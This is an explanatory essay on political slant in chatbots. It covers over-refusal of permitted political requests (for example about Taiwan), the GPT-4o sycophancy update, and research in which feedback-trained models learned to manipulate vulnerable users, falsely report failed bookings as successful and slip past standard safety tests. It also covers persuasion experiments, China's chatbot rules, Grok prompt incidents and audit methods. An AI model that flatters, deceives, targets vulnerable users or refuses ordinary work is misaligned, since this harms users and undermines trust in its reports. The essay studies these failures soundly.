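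The last explanation is that somebody trained the model to protect particular leaders without publishing the rule. The Board's test can't exclude this, and it is more plausible for DeepSeek, which has to comply with Chinese law, than for the American companies. At Google, such a rule would have had to apply to Gemini 3 Pro but not Gemini 3 Flash, protect Thailand's king but not Turkey's president, and allow two of the five flyers about Xi Jinping. This is possible because tuning teaches rules imperfectly, but there is no positive evidence for it.

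### What Taiwan and the flyers suggest

None of the four explanations easily accounts for the refusals about Taiwan, a democracy that doesn't imprison its critics or enforce any law against mocking its president. Across the ten models, an average of 23.5% of requests for flyers and poems about Taiwan were refused, compared with 11.1% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the others. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 82.5% and 47.5%.

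Some rows in the Board's table on Taiwan appear to have the wrong labels. The row for Gemini 3 Flash gives 25.0% for Taiwan and 2.6% for the other four, which averages 7.1% over all five. The Board's text gives 0% for Gemini 3 Flash but 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which matches that average. The same check suggests that all the Google and DeepSeek rows were swapped, as were the rows for the two OpenAI models. The Claude rows agree with the text, and the averages across all ten models don't depend on the labels.

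Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for flyers attacking Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te. The Chinese government often criticizes Lai and would presumably welcome such flyers, so deference to Beijing wouldn't explain the refusals either.

Refusal by resemblance explains this case better. Many requests about Taiwan concern its dispute with China. Developers might well want models to be cautious about that dispute, and the training could also make them refuse to write a limerick about Taiwan's parliament. A developer may also have taught its models to be wary of foreign propaganda aimed at Taiwan, and the refusals would then be a side effect of a sensible precaution. Both ideas are guesses, and only the developers have the tuning data to check them. Resemblance is also a suspect explanation because almost any two requests resemble each other in some way, so it could account for almost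 any refusal.

The gap between flyers and poems resembles a pattern found in research on Chinese censors, who often tolerate criticism but suppress posts that could help people organise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models for this distinction by changing one feature of a request at a time. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. Their refusals also depended more on whether the request could help people organise than on whether it criticised the government. They were more likely to refuse help with a peaceful rally supporting the government than help with merely expressing an opinion.

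A model that refused only requests that might offend the government would not refuse one for such a rally. Still, Liu and colleagues say they can't tell whether regulation, training data or alignment choices caused the pattern. The American models in the Board's study may refuse flyers because flyers look like political campaigning. GPT-5 mini, for instance, objected to "persuasive political messaging" in free and unfree countries alike. The Board asked only for flyers criticizing governments. Comparing these with supportive flyers would help show whether the models avoid criticism of governments or political campaigning in general.

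No single explanation covers the whole pattern. Concern for users and absorbed law together account for much of the gap between the two groups of countries, and caution applied too broadly is the most likely explanation for Taiwan. Suzor, who led the Board's study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the cause is unknown, but that inadequate checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

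### The companies' replies

The companies have said little in public. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Anthropic and OpenAI did answer the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *中國式審查正滲入美國AI模型 相關公司改善意願低*, a Chinese-language summary from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Anthropic said it had made major progress in reducing excessive refusals in its latest models. OpenAI referred to its published policy, under which a model should never avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial.

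Suzor was less guarded with the *Journal* than in his own essay, and named two main causes: a safety feature meant to protect users in places such as China, and companies giving the problem too little attention. He has met staff from several leading American laboratories since the study came out, but doubts that the companies will change.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on later models, so Anthropic's claim of progress remains untested on these prompts. A repeat would have to compare refusal rates between countries, not just overall. If Claude Sonnet 4's rates both fell by half, to 8% and 30%, it would still be almost four times as likely to refuse requests about restrictive governments.

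## Can a model learn to manipulate users without being told to?

Training a model on people's approval can also slant its answers depending on who is asking, whereas the slants described so far depend mostly on the subject and wording of the question.

Suppose the developer of the dock strike chatbot adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and trains the model on the clicks. A retired crane driver writes that the port company obviously faked its inspection records, and asks what caused the strike. He clicks thumbs-up 70% of the time if the answer agrees with him, and 50% of the time if it says the evidence is mixed. The same rates hold for a retired manager who blames the union. The developer only wants satisfied users and takes no side in the strike. But RLHF makes higher-scoring answers more likely whatever the reason for their scores, so the driver and the manager could end up with opposite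 accounts of the same strike.

This is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model may praise weak work or abandon a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?". Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. In 2023 they found that human raters and reward models both sometimes preferred a convincing, flattering answer to a true one.

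### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, when it released an update over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of extravagant praise. The model congratulated somebody who claimed to have stopped taking psychiatric medication, and it described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as ready for investors. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also fuelled anger, reinforced negative emotions and urged impulsive actions.

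OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

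Adding a useful extra signal to training can teach a model to flatter users. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the clicks have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.7 − 0.2w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.2w. Training therefore favours the flattering answer once w exceeds 0.25, even though the main signal still ranks the honest one higher.

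Most of OpenAI's checks before the launch looked good, but its tests of the model's behaviour didn't measure sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

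The trial with users was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well in a test that counts them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click records a user's immediate reaction to an answer, and people may take longer to notice that a chatbot agrees with everything.

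By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

This explanation comes from OpenAI, which calls it an early assessment and gives no results for the same update without the new signal. Willison (2025) found the company's first statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good report on a computer outage. The clicks probably contributed to the flattery, but outsiders can't tell how much.

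The flattery falls somewhere between an unnoticed effect and an accepted one on the scale of intent. Nobody told the model to flatter users, and OpenAI's published rules discouraged it. However, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company launched the update despite a warning that something was off. "Unnoticed" seems closer because OpenAI didn't understand what was wrong at the time. If it had kept the update after that Sunday, the flattery would have become an accepted effect.

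### Singling out the users who respond

About five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on users' approval could push models toward manipulation. Their models are now old, so the results don't measure how current models behave. But the study isolates the effect of approval better than the GPT-4o case, in which several things changed at once.

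They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already tuned to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users played by other language models. The simulated users rated the conversations, the researchers tuned the model on the best and worst ones, and the cycle repeated until satisfaction stopped rising. They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.
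- In booking, a tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- In advice, users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks.
- In politics, users' questions revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

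Real people seeking help often prefer a hard truth to encouragement, so the team repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rewarding harmful answers. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes didn't call anyone gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

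An example with invented numbers shows why 2% can be enough. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. Honest advice for everyone gets 78.8% approval, and encouragement for everyone gets 11.6%. Giving each group what it likes gets 80.2%, the highest possible figure. The developer would see approval rise 1.4 points above the figure for honest advice and might well take that for an improvement.

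A model can tailor manipulation to a person only if the conversation reveals something about the person judging the answer. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so a model trained with ordinary RLHF can learn to exploit only the weaknesses that raters tend to share. Users reveal much more about themselves, especially to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations.

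The obvious remedies didn't work well. Mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training reduced the harm only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it mostly changed the form of the deception. Instead of lying about a failed booking, the model learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

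Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change, even in the most harmful models. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. Adding safety examples improved the scores without making the therapy conversations much safer, probably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful answers. The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that they exposed it within days, but a model that misled one user in fifty might never attract the same attention.

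The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although nobody had trained it on written reasoning. As with refusals, the stated reason was a poor guide to the cause, which here was the reward.

The study's main weakness is its simulated users, which the researchers set up to reward harmful answers. The results therefore show what training does with such rewards, but not how often real people give them. The researchers themselves call the set-up of the advice conversations unrealistic. The same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't a quirk of one small model. The GPT-4o case adds similar evidence from real users' clicks, but it involved broad flattery, and there is no sign that the model singled out a vulnerable minority.

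### Flattery in newer models

Later tests found sycophancy in many commercial models, though the rates depend heavily on what counts as sycophancy. SycEval, a 2025 test with mathematical and medical questions, reported an overall rate of 58% across GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, but this includes cases in which pressure from the user moved a model to the correct answer. BrokenMath, which presents models with plausible but false mathematical claims, found that even the best model went along with them 29% of the time. In a 2026 survey of 106 experts, most agreed that sycophancy is a serious problem but disagreed about which behaviours qualify.

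Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions, and Google said that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic than earlier versions. Both companies have since released newer models. The improvement may also vary between users, since researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in 2026 that personalisation can intensify flattery. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

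Flattery can strengthen a belief without adding any evidence for it. Suppose the crane driver is 60% sure the company faked its records. He thinks the chatbot agrees with true claims 80% of the time and with false ones 40% of the time, so each agreement doubles the odds that he is right. If he treats three agreements as independent evidence, his confidence rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and then 92%. But if the chatbot agrees with everybody, its agreement isn't evidence that he is right, and his confidence should stay at 60%.

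This user trusts the chatbot too much, but in a formal model that researchers at MIT and the University of Washington published in 2026, even an ideally rational user can spiral into false beliefs if the assistant is sycophantic enough. Neither stopping the assistant from making things up nor warning the user in advance fully prevents this.

### Writing and talking with a slanted model

Flattery pushes users towards opinions they already hold, so its effects on a whole population may partly cancel out. A slant that is the same for everyone, however, pushes all users in the same direction. Several experiments have tested whether such a slant changes people's views, but in most of them the researchers created the slant deliberately.

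In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested ways to continue their text and had hidden instructions to favour one side. People whose assistant praised social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

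This was partly convenience, since the effect on the posts was larger among people who wrote quickly. But participants' opinions changed too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is usually considered small. Most participants called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that it was one-sided.

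Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* (2026). Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that warnings before or after the writing task didn't prevent the shift, and that suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments.

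The researchers think people change their minds partly because they write the slanted opinions themselves. But Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text. If that's right, writing the opinions can't be the whole explanation. The aggregator puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, but this figure is second-hand.

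Conversations can have similar effects. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The researchers made the slanted versions by adding hidden instructions to each message. In one task, people learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four services.

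On subjects that liberals usually support, the conservative model reduced support among both parties. The odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction were about four times as high as with the neutral model (regression coefficients of 1.44 and 1.42). In the budget task, Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

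The slanted and neutral models used much the same persuasion techniques in the budget task, but they framed the choices differently. For example, the conservative model emphasised security and the liberal one fairness. Only 54% of the people who talked to a slanted model recognised the slant. Those who did were apparently influenced as much as the others, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

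### Models that nobody told to persuade

Fisher's neutral model unexpectedly moved people towards the liberal position on subjects that liberals support. An unintended slant could explain this, but learning about an obscure subject from any source might have the same effect. Experiments with ordinary models are a better guide.

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai et al., 2024) studied 935 registered American voters before the 2024 presidential election, when Joe Biden was still expected to face Donald Trump. Of these, 695 discussed the candidates' policies with GPT-4, Claude 3 or Llama 3. The researchers didn't ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden, even when they talked to Trump supporters.

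Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead in a simulated vote grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. The lead is less informative than the average because somebody who moved from an even split to 51–49 counted as a new Biden voter, so the lead could grow much faster than opinions changed.

The other 240 voters wrote their thoughts about the candidates without a chatbot. Compared with them, voters who used a model moved towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points. This comparison can't separate the effect of the slant from that of everything else in the conversation, such as new information about policies. Llama 3 favoured Biden most but had the smallest overall effect, while GPT-4 favoured him least but had the largest. The differences between these effects are within the margin of error. Among people who started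 out undecided, however, shifts were larger when the answers supported Biden more strongly. The slant may therefore have influenced undecided voters, but the evidence is weaker for everyone else.

A later experiment found no such effect. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had voters discuss a policy issue with a model and measured whether they moved towards its position. When the model hadn't been told to argue for one side, the conversations had no detectable effect, and the results ruled out any effect large enough to meet the threshold the researchers had registered in advance as meaningful. Telling the model to argue for one side increased the shift by more than 10 percentage points, which explains why the average across all conversations was 3.5 points.

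The two studies used different models, subjects and measures, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But Aldahoul's result is strong evidence against a large effect from an ordinary conversation about policy. It also shows why experiments in which a model is told to persuade can't measure the effect of an unintended slant. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. That is evidence of what a model can do when told to persuade people, but a chatbot explaining a dock strike normally has no such goal.

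### From experiments to everyday use

The slants that researchers create are also stronger than those in ordinary chatbots. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong one, and 86% of the complete sentences their assistant suggested supported the intended side. Aldahoul and colleagues measured ordinary slants by giving five newer models the opening political questions from 883 real ChatGPT conversations. Three other models judged the answers, including ChatGPT's original ones:

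| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |

Every model leaned liberal overall, but most of its answers were neutral. The judges agreed only moderately, so small differences in the table mean little. An answer labeled neutral could also still leave out facts like the crane inspections.

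Another limit is that Fisher and Jakesch measured opinions straight after the task, and Potter and colleagues warn that the effects of political campaigns usually fade. They also cite work by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months. But GPT-4's task in that study was to change people's minds, so we can't tell from this result how long the effect of an unintended slant would last.

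Outside an experiment, people also read newspapers, talk to friends and may use several chatbots. This could weaken any one model's influence, though less so if the other chatbots had the same slant. But somebody may use the same chatbot for years, while Fisher's participants exchanged only about five messages with theirs on average. Many of Potter's participants wanted to continue the conversation. None of these experiments shows whether small effects would build up or fade with prolonged use. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to ordinary chatbots with different slants and survey them months later.

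## How does deliberate control differ, and can outsiders tell?

In most of these persuasion experiments, researchers slanted the models on purpose. Some governments and companies do the same with real chatbots. China has written rules for it, and two American companies have had to explain publicly how their own instructions went wrong. Documents or admissions confirm these cases, so we can use them to test whether an outsider could recognise deliberate control from the answers alone.

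### China's rules for chatbots

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values". The rules prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, and these prohibitions are broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary criticism. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

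A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), adds numerical targets. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba are among the organisations that helped to draft it. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and includes these requirements and test methods:

- Developers sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
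- They keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.
- They write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, covering every language the service supports, and update both sets every month.
- In tests on at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

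The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model that refuses everything about China would therefore fail, so developers have to teach it to answer some questions about Chinese politics and refuse others. This should produce sharp boundaries between neighbouring subjects.

The standard also requires developers who use foreign training data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, without specifying a proportion. A Chinese model's slant could therefore come from its training text and still be deliberate.

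Standards of this type are recommendations, but this one may become binding in practice, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer of the 2024 draft. Developers run the tests themselves, and then the authorities run their own before a service can launch. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, recommends a refusal rate of at least 97% because provincial regulators often demand more than the standard does.

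### Instructions that went wrong at xAI and Google

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction without approval and that the company had removed it.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It promised stricter review of such changes and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

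In July, Grok's published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July the bot praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. xAI deleted that instruction, but when it later apologised, it blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. Under these, the bot was supposed to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not be afraid of offending people, so it echoed extremist users.

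In February and May, an individual apparently wanted roughly the slant that users saw, though xAI says the company itself did not. In July, people had written the instructions, but there is no sign that anyone wanted the result.

A case from the same month looked deliberate but probably wasn't. The new Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on some contested questions before answering them. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt. xAI said the model, when asked for its opinion, had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk had said.

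An instruction meant to prevent one slant in Google's Gemini chatbot caused another. In February 2024, users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Nazi era received some that showed Black and Asian people. Other users found that it wouldn't draw white people at all. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people. The next day, it explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people because somebody who asks for a football player may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Google said the model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused harmless requests.

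An outsider who saw only the pictures could have wrongly concluded that Google wanted to rewrite history, or that such an absurd result couldn't have come from an instruction.

### Do China's rules explain the refusals?

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the subjects from events that China had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Each question was a request to tell the user about a person, event, law or organisation, usually repeated in 100 separate conversations.

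When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models, versions of GPT and Llama 2, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

The results for errors were less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key points of a correct one. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were at about 8%, within the 6% to 10% range of the GPT models. Pan and Xu left Llama out of this measure because it sometimes answered in English. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A censor is unlikely to have ordered that answer, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that such errors can also occur when a model has little information about the subject.

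Some answers omitted the main point. When asked about internet censorship, for example, a Chinese model left out the national firewall and said the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". The study doesn't give a separate rate for omissions, so answer length has to serve as a rough guide. Chinese models wrote shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. But much of this gap comes from GPT-4o, which averaged nearly 1,000 characters in their supporting data. ChatGLM and DeepSeek both wrote more than Llama 2 and at least about as much as GPT-4. The study is therefore strong evidence that the models differ in how often they refuse, but much weaker evidence that they differ in what they omit.

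Chinese and American developers have different legal duties, but they also differ in their training text, customers and resources. Pan and Xu used three comparisons to separate the effects of these differences.

They asked the same questions in English. If Chinese training text caused the refusals, a model should refuse less often in English. The models did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that training text isn't the whole explanation. But asking in English doesn't remove the influence of Chinese text, because what a model learns in one language partly carries over to others. For instance, in the Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues, Chinese scripts changed English answers too.

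Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these much less often than the more sensitive questions. If the models were simply weaker, or their customers preferred caution, the two refusal rates should have been similar.

This comparison is good evidence against the idea that Chinese models are generally weak or cautious, but it doesn't separate the effects of regulation from those of training text. Pan and Xu chose the 30 subjects by their own judgment, then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information about them. Subjects that Baidu covers are probably also better covered in Chinese training text. A model trained on text from a censored web could therefore do worse on sensitive subjects even if nobody had told it to avoid them.

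The last comparison was between versions released before and after the 2023 rules took effect. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one whose tested version came out before the rules. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it's only one model, and Pan and Xu say its academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

They conclude that regulation may be an important factor, but that their study doesn't establish it as the cause. A stronger conclusion seems reasonable for refusals. A model that has read little about a dissident is more likely to write something vague or false than to decline, and the American models rarely declined although they presumably trained on Chinese web text too. BaiChuan also refused most often on democracy movements and ethnic issues, and hardly ever on leaders and policies, much as the later standard separates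 what models should refuse from what they should answer. The false answers could easily come from either regulation or limited training data.

The law, however, is stronger evidence for this conclusion than the refusal rates are. If people outside China didn't know about the 2023 rules, they could also explain the same rates by supposing that several Chinese developers had copied an overcautious set of example answers from one another.

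### What other comparisons can show

Comparing models from different developers, as Pan and Xu did, shows whether a behaviour is specific to one model or group. *R1dacted* (2025) calls a refusal "local" if DeepSeek's R1 model refuses and a set of reference models does not, and "global" if they all refuse. A local refusal could come from an instruction or an unusual dataset, and a global one could come from shared training text or a rule that every developer follows, such as a widely accepted law.

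Differences between languages are better at revealing the influence of training text, because that text differs by language. For example, Waight and colleagues found higher favourability in the languages of countries with less press freedom. But an instruction can also work unevenly across languages if the developer tested it mainly in one.

If a developer publishes both the base model and the tuned one, an outsider can compare them to find out whether a slant appeared before or during tuning. A slant already in the base model didn't come from the rating guidelines, although it could come from a deliberate filter on the training text. If the slant appeared during tuning, it could come from the guidelines or from example answers somebody chose for other reasons, as in the *Value Drifts* experiments.

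A sudden change in a model's answers on one subject usually points to a system prompt or a filter, because anyone with access can edit these in minutes, while new pretraining takes much longer to reach users. To detect the change, an outsider needs answers to the same questions from before and after it. Users didn't need this comparison with Grok in May 2025, because the bot raised South Africa in conversations about baseball. A prompt that made the port company look better in answers about the dock strike could go unnoticed unless somebody had been asking about the strike every week.

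Published prompts are more direct evidence of intent, especially when every change is dated. But outsiders usually can't confirm that the published prompt is complete or that it is the one in use. For example, the old instructions that xAI blamed in July entered through other code. A prompt also doesn't show what raters rewarded during tuning. A company's published rules have a similar limit, since behaviour that breaks them could come from a training failure or an unpublished exception.

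Outsiders can also compare a model's reasoning with its final answer when the model shows both. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* did this with DeepSeek on sensitive subjects and found that some facts in the reasoning were missing from the answers. Missing training text can't explain why a model leaves out a fact it has just written down, but the comparison doesn't identify who wanted the fact left out, if anybody did. Researchers can also measure the internals of an open-weight model, as Tam did when she found that partisan structure in Llama had survived tuning. But her measurements couldn't show whether Meta had targeted politics specifically or a neutral tone in general.

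### Auditing the same model on different hosts

The most informative comparison available to an outsider is probably between copies of one model that different companies run. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, included two such pairs in a statistical audit. Their term "proprietary alignment" means behaviour that a provider has shaped to suit its own objectives. The audit has five steps:

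1. The auditor chooses a target model, a subject on which it may be slanted, and several models from other developers for comparison.
2. A language model (here GPT-4o) writes questions on that subject, and every model answers all of them.
3. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, processes each answer. The auditor measures how far the target's answer is from each of the others.
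4. Another language model rates every answer on a scale that runs from factual to openly censored.
5. Statistical tests check whether the target differs from the other models by more than they differ among themselves.

For step 3, with K models, the target's score on one question is

(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₍K−1₎) / (K − 1)

where each d is the distance to one other model's answer. The final score is the average over all questions. For step 4, the auditor subtracts the median rating of the other models from the target's rating on each question, then takes the median of these differences. Arbabi and Kerschbaum used medians because the ratings are ordered labels, and the step from 2 to 3 needn't mean the same as the step from 7 to 8.

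The study compared eight systems, including DeepSeek-R1 hosted by DeepSeek and by Amazon, the chatbot Meta AI, and Llama 4 Maverick, a published model from the family behind that chatbot. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite acted as judges.

| Subject | Target | Target's distance | Other models' distance | Rating gap on a 10-point scale (two judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (100 questions) | DeepSeek-R1, own service | 0.056 | 0.023 | 6 and 7 |
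| United States (100 questions) | DeepSeek-R1, own service | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0 and 0 |
| Meta (50 questions) | Meta AI | 0.052 | 0.027 | 2.75 and 2.5 |

DeepSeek's own service stood out on questions about China but not on sensitive American subjects, so the result doesn't reflect general caution about politics. The DeepSeek model on Amazon's servers didn't stand out on the China questions. Meta AI stood out on questions about Meta, but Llama 4 Maverick didn't.

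If two hosts run the same trained parameters, training text can't explain why their answers differ. The cause has to be something one host adds, such as a system prompt, a filter or extra tuning. People write or choose all of these, so an instruction is much more likely. But it can be hard to tell which instruction. Meta AI's answers could come from a rule against discussing Meta's scandals or from a general rule to be careful about accusations against companies. Asking Meta AI the same kinds of questions about Google and Amazon would help to separate the two. Comparing hosts also depends on both running the same model, which an outsider can't check for a company's own chatbot.

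The distance measure can mislead when used alone. When Arbabi and Kerschbaum treated each model in turn as the target, the measure also flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI on the American questions, where they had no reason to suspect either model. Both judges cleared the two models, so the distances probably reflected differences in style. The researchers recommend using distance as a first screen and the judges' ratings to confirm what it flags.

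The choice of comparison models matters even more, because the majority determines what counts as normal. Most of the models were Western, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that a set of Chinese models could have given different results. If all seven comparison models were censored, a model that openly discussed the Tiananmen Square protests might stand out instead.

To check that the audit could detect a known slant, the researchers trained a small Llama model on answers about China from DeepSeek's own service and from Claude. The larger DeepSeek's share of the answers, the more the trained model deviated, which is good evidence that the measure works. But a developer who collected DeepSeek's answers in bulk and never read them could end up with a model that deviates just as much. Arbabi and Kerschbaum say that the framework measures whether a model deviates from its peers, not whether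 anyone intended it to.

### Signs of an instruction or a by-product

The documented cases suggest several signs that favour one explanation over the other, but each has a counterexample.

| Sign | Favours | Why | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording in many answers | Instruction | A filter or rule often returns a fixed text | "Good luck!" ended 73% of the programming exercises that a model wrote for the K2 Team, and nobody had wanted that |
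| A sharp boundary around one topic | Instruction | Somebody had to define the topic | Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more criticism of Taiwan's government than of other free countries' governments, with no known rule behind it |
| Sudden onset | Instruction | Prompts and filters change faster than training text | GPT-4o's flattery arrived with a single update in 2025, against OpenAI's own rules |
| A slant that benefits the developer or its owner | Instruction | The developer has a motive | Grok 4 looked up Musk's views although its system prompt didn't tell it to |
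| A slant on only one host | Instruction | The host added something to the model | xAI blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on old instructions that it had restored by accident |
| Effects that vary gradually by language | By-product | The amount of slanted text varies too | Chinese models under content rules also refuse more in Chinese than in English |
| The same slant in many developers' models | By-product | Developers train on much of the same web | Chinese developers have to follow the same content rules |
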